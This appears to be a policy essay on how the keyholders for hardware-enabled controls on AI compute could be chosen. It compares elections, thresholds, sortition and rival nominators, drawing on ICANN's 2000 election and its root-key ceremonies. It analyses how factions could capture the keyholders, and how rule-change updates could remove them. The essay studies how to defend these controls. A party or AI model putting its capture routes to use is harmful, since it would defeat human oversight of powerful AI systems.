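If a company appoints the keyholders, its chief executive can choose friends, and if a government appoints them, the president can do the same. Letting keyholders pick their own successors avoids both problems, but then nobody outside the group can replace keyholders who grow too close to the company or stop paying attention. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that multiparty control could give enormous power to everyone with a veto. The people who would be affected by those vetoes have a fair claim to some say in who holds them.

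Elections would give the public a say in who holds the keys. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as the way people keep a government's goals aligned with their own, because a government that strays too far loses office. An elected keyholder who refused a president's request could also point to a personal mandate, which a company employee would not have. Supporters of Mexico's reform made similar promises about elected judges.

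### When a threshold protects

Suppose nine people hold keys and any five of them can approve an action. A faction, perhaps a party or a group of executives, has a 0.3 probability of controlling each keyholder, and control of one keyholder makes control of another no more likely. The chance that the faction controls at least five is:

P = Σ<sub>*i*=5..9</sub> C(9, *i*) × 0.3<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.7<sup>9−*i*</sup> ≈ 9.9%

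The threshold reduces the faction's chance of control from 30% for any one person to roughly 10% for the system. But if voters accept or reject the nine candidates as a single slate, the faction has a 30% chance of holding all nine keys, which would meet any threshold.

Real elections would probably fall between these two cases. The fourth column below assumes that one election in ten is a slate contest and that in the rest, the faction wins or loses each seat independently.

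| Approvals needed | Faction can approve alone: independent seats | Faction can approve alone: slate contest | Faction can approve alone: slate contest one time in ten | Faction can block: independent seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 30% | 11.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 30% | 5.3% | 27.0% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 30% | 3.4% | 53.7% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 30% | 3.0% | 96.0% |

With a threshold of seven, almost 90% of the faction's chance of taking over comes from the occasional slate contest. Raising the threshold from seven to nine would barely reduce the risk, while preventing slate contests would nearly eliminate it. A high threshold also makes blocking easy.

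Staggered elections help, especially alongside a high threshold. If voters choose three keyholders in each of three years, and a faction's slate has a 30% chance of taking each group of three, the faction gets at least five keys 21.6% of the time and at least seven only 2.7% of the time. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a party that is popular one year often stays popular the next.

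The voting method can also make capture harder. Mexico's method allowed a small bloc to fill every Supreme Court seat by copying one list. Under the single transferable vote, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate who reaches a set share of the vote wins a seat. With nine keyholders, that share is about a tenth, so a faction would need about half the vote to be sure of five keys and about 70% to be sure of seven.

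### ICANN's election of 2000

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, once let internet users elect part of its board. Its founders had set aside nine of the 19 seats for representatives of ordinary users. In October 2000, users elected five of them, one for each region of the world.

Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register online to vote in ICANN's election, and then had to enter a code sent by post. ICANN expected about 20,000 people, but some 158,000 registered, 76,183 activated their membership and 34,035 voted, according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*. The report describes the election as largely open, competitive and transparent, but its author was not fully independent, having sat on the committee that designed the election.

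The Asia-Pacific contest became a competition between countries. In May 2000 only 338 people in Japan had registered. Japanese industry, with strong government support, then began a campaign warning that Japan might lose its representation on the board. By the end of July, registrations had risen to 38,931 in Japan and from 41 to 33,670 in China, where officials seem to have responded with their own campaign. *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, found that many Japanese companies had emailed their employees to encourage them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. The candidate they backed, Masanobu Katoh of Fujitsu, won 78.4% of the region's vote.

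In a February 2002 report for ICANN (2002), the organisation's president, M. Stuart Lynn, called elections by a self-selected pool of unknown voters "fatally flawed". Lynn argued that the vote was open to capture and fraud because the world has no electoral roll and no consistent way to verify identity, and that the issue had used up much of a small organisation's time and money. Lynn also thought governments had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand volunteers. In its March 2002 resolution, ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002), the board likewise referred to "an easily captureable pool" and said it was not persuaded that global elections were the best way to represent users.

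The Japanese campaign suggests the fear was reasonable. But users had elected only five of the 19 directors, so most of those who ended the elections had never stood in one. Karl Auerbach (2002), one of the five, wrote in his public *Diary* that ICANN had not published the resolutions before the March meeting and that most had reached directors only a few hours before it. An elected outsider can contribute a candid public account like this even without the votes to win.

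ICANN's board ruled out direct elections only for the time being, according to a statement from ICANN's study committee archived by Politech. A reform committee then rejected Lynn's plan to replace the users' seats with government ones, as Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal* reported.

Most of the faults in ICANN's election would matter more in an election for compute keyholders, because an ICANN director has only one vote on a board that meets in public, while a keyholder could help start something that nobody can undo.

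### Who makes the ballot, and who votes?

A committee appointed by ICANN's board nominated some of the candidates, and members could add others by petition, up to a total of seven per region. ICANN first suggested that petitioners would need the support of 10% of a region's members. Critics thought that was impossible because candidates couldn't contact members directly, and the board settled on 2%. In Europe, ICANN nominated five of the seven candidates, and voters elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, the spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group.

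A petition is probably the best feature for a keyholder election to copy, because it lets people onto the ballot without the approval of anyone in power. The requirement should be a fixed number of signatures rather than a percentage of members. In ICANN's Asia-Pacific region, candidates needed endorsements from 2% of members, so a rush of Japanese registrations raised the number for everyone and kept candidates from smaller countries off the ballot. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan got 765 endorsements, three short of the 768 ICANN required. By the study's arithmetic, 765 should have been enough for a region with 38,246 members, and the study could not establish why ICANN had set the figure higher.

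Deciding who should vote is harder. If the citizens of one country choose the keyholders, the state can use its existing electoral roll, so voters are neither self-selected nor anonymous. But the same citizens also elect the president, so one surge of support for a party could decide both elections in its favor. People in other countries would have no say, though a misused AI system might harm them too.

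A worldwide vote would include them but repeat the problems of ICANN's election. Each region elected one director, though 130 people voted in Africa and 17,745 in Asia-Pacific. Sixty-six votes would have guaranteed the African seat, and a medium-sized company could supply that many from its own staff. A compute key could be worth much more to a company than a seat on ICANN's board.

### What can voters know, and who can organise them?

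Each ICANN candidate had a web page with a biography, a statement of up to 1,000 words and up to 750 words on possible conflicts of interest. Nobody checked the disclosures. Candidates also answered questions in an online forum. The Carter Center's observer found the debate there surprisingly substantial, though boring for the average user.

Candidates for keyholder could do the same, and an outside body could verify what they say about their shares in AI companies and past jobs with them. But keyholders most need to be willing to refuse when powerful people demand approval, and voters can learn little about that from a biography. A record of resisting an employer or a government would be better evidence, though few candidates would have one.

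Voters who know little depend on whoever tells them how to vote. The organisers of Japan's campaign later said they had checked ICANN's rules and found nothing against what they did. A ban might have deterred large companies that cared about their reputation, but it would probably not stop anonymous organisers. In Mexico, people kept spreading voting lists after the electoral authority had forbidden it.

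ICANN's separate regional contests limited the Japanese campaign to one seat. Katoh's 13,913 votes were 41% of all those cast worldwide. If every voter had chosen five directors from a single worldwide list, a bloc of that size could have won all five seats, as voting lists may have done in Mexico. CBS News reported that ICANN divided the world into regions to limit American influence, but protection against slates would be reason enough to elect keyholders by region.

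### Who certifies the result?

ICANN registered its own voters, and an outside company counted the votes. The registration server could not handle a late surge of applicants, which led to rumours that ICANN was deliberately blocking people from Asia. The board had wanted a committee of qualified people to monitor the election, but the committee never began work, partly because the independent people considered for it lacked the time. A company or government whose AI systems need the keyholders' approval should not run the keyholders' election, even if it would do so honestly, because the losers would have little reason to believe the result.

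An elected judge takes office once other officials recognise the result, but an elected keyholder also needs the chips to accept their signature. In one off-switch design that Ansari describes, the manufacturer builds the public keys permanently into the chip. An election could not change them, so a new keyholder would have to take over the old one's secret key and trust that nobody had copied it. Chips could instead accept an updated list of keyholders. Whoever signs that list could then overrule the voters by leaving out the winner, so no company or official should be able to sign it alone.

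### Who can remove keyholders?

If a president or company can dismiss keyholders, the others will notice the first dismissal, as Bolivia's constitutional judges probably did when three colleagues lost their seats. Keyholders must still be removable, since people take bribes, fall ill and lose their keys. One option is to require a court or an outside panel to find a specific breach before a keyholder is removed. An alternate chosen in the same election would then fill the vacancy, so that nobody could gain a seat by forcing someone out.

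Unlike judges, keyholders could be removed through a software update to the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an update could change who may approve later updates and how many votes those updates need. If any five of nine keyholders could approve this kind of update as well as ordinary requests, a faction that held five keys once could delete the other four and would not need to win a majority again.

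The obvious defence is to require more approvals for changing the rules than for ordinary use, and to publish each change some weeks before it takes effect. Some rules could also be made impossible for the keyholders to change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) attributes the original vision for such chips to David Dalrymple. In that vision, each set of rules would limit the sets that could follow it. The paper concludes that important parts of the vision are probably infeasible at first, for political as well as technical reasons. Permanent rules are also risky, because a faction that gained control before they were fixed could make its own position permanent.

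### What happens when terms expire?

InternetNews' *ICANN Stifling Public's Voice?* reported that four of ICANN's first directors, appointed for one year, stayed long past their terms and that critics called them "board squatters". Like the Bolivian judges who extended their own terms, they had no elected successors.

The effect of a late election for compute keyholders depends on what chips do when approvals stop. If they shut down, the delay could close data centres that hospitals and businesses rely on, and there would be strong pressure to let the old keyholders stay on. If they keep running, the company gains by delaying the election, because it goes unchecked while there are too few keyholders. Aarne and Petrie have a partial answer for disagreements among states. In their proposal, rule updates expire and a new update needs every approver, but a majority can extend an existing one.

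A better approach is to choose alternates on the day keyholders are elected and have their keys ready. When a term ends, the alternate's key should automatically replace the old one, which should stop working.

### How ICANN chooses the people who guard its root key

ICANN has keyholders of its own, and it does not elect them. A security system called DNSSEC lets computers check that the information they receive about a domain name is genuine, through a chain of checks that begins with a single root key. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. Volunteers from the internet community, known as trusted community representatives, help activate the devices at formal ceremonies.

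The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the part of ICANN's operation that manages the root key, describes the keyholders' roles in its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. Fourteen officers attend one or two ceremonies a year and look after keys to the safe-deposit boxes where IANA keeps the smart cards that activate the devices. Seven other people hold cards that can decrypt a backup after a catastrophe.

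Anyone may apply by sending a statement of interest, except people who work for ICANN or for Verisign, a company that helps manage the root. When a place falls vacant, IANA reviews the statements for integrity, sound judgement and a range of countries and backgrounds, and runs background checks on the people it prefers. Officers can be required to retire after five years, but IANA replaces at most one per ceremony for this reason. Officers who resign must stay on until a successor is ready, much as Bolivia's judges claimed to be doing. The rule is less dangerous here because about ten backups are waiting and the officers do not control when their successors arrive.

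IANA therefore picks the people who watch it, discusses the candidates in private and decides when they retire. Elections are supposed to prevent arrangements like this, but it is tolerable here because the representatives have very little discretion. They check that a ceremony follows a known procedure and tell others what they saw. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one representative describes witnessing the ceremony as a way to build public trust. An officer who ignored a breach would have to hope that every other witness ignored it too.

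A compute keyholder's job would be harder if it included judging whether a government's reason for using an AI system was legitimate. It would be closer to the root-key model if the keyholder only confirmed that a request met published conditions, such as a court order and a completed safety test. Limiting keyholders' discretion in this way might do more to prevent capture than changing how they are chosen, though somebody would still have to write the conditions.

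### Where the comparison with courts fails

Judges usually decide in public and publish their reasons. Without that record, nobody could have seen how inconsistent the Bolivian tribunal's two re-election rulings were. Compute keyholders might make only one important decision in a term, within hours, about a system whose details are secret. Voters could re-elect a captured keyholder several times without seeing anything to object to.

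Some of the secrecy is unavoidable. Keyholders need to understand a training run before they vote on it, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes, but the details may be commercially sensitive. Cryptographic proofs might one day confirm particular facts about a run without revealing the rest. For now, Ansari reports, nobody can verify a workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data, so even honest keyholders might have to rely on the company's description of what they are approving.

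Courts also hear from both sides, and a higher court can often correct a mistake. A keyholder may hear only from whoever wants the approval, and an appeal is little use after someone has used an AI system to take over a government. A slower process in which an official argues against each request would make keyholders more like judges, but less useful in an emergency.

The keys are also more valuable to capture than a court, because courts depend on other people to obey them, while a chip can be built not to run without enough signatures. A government that wanted to get around this would have to break the hardware, find other chips or put pressure on the keyholders. Elections make keyholders easier to pressure, because voters have to know who the candidates are, and that information also helps kidnappers and blackmailers find their targets.

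Keyholders could still give voters something to judge. They could publish their votes and reasons after a delay, perhaps a year, with the sensitive parts removed. An independent tester could mix realistic requests that break the rules in with genuine ones, and publish how many of the rule-breaking requests each keyholder approved. These tests would catch carelessness better than disloyalty, since a captured keyholder could refuse every bad request except the one that whoever controlled them wanted approved.

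### Random selection and rival nominators

Drawing keyholders by lot from the adult population, known as sortition, would make their loyalties nearly independent of one another. If 30% of adults were loyal to a faction, a random nine would include at least five loyalists 9.9% of the time, as in the first example, and nobody could organise a slate. Sortition protects less well against a dominant party. If the party had 60% support, at least five of the nine would be supporters 73% of the time, and at least seven would be 23% of the time. Most of a party's voters would presumably refuse to help it seize power, so these figures exaggerate the danger. The greater weakness is that people drawn by lot may be inexperienced, and anyone could start trying to bribe or threaten them immediately after the draw.

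Rival bodies could also each name some of the keyholders. ICANN chooses some of its directors in a similar way, through a nominating committee whose delegates come from different groups. The bylaws in ICANN's *Nominating Committee* give five votes to delegates chosen by a committee that represents users and two to delegates of business users, among others. The board appoints the chair, who has no vote. A letter on CircleID, a website about the internet industry, calls the nominating committee fundamentally flawed and complains that the board ignored advice from two independent reviews on protecting unaffiliated directors.

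Having several nominators is a safeguard only while they remain rivals, and two of Mexico's three screening committees were never rivals to each other. The major states in Aarne and Petrie's scheme would be harder to unite because they compete with each other, although their keyholders would answer to governments rather than directly to the public. A foreign government might also refuse a legitimate request in order to slow down a competitor.

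Combining the methods would make the capture of any one of them less dangerous. Suppose voters elect three keyholders, a lottery selects three, and rival bodies name three, and seven of the nine must approve a request. Any two groups have only six keys, so every request would need approval from at least one person in each group, and a slate that swept the election would still need four more approvals. But any group of three could also block a request. This arrangement would therefore suit keys that allow dangerous uses of AI better than keys that people might need quickly to shut a system down.
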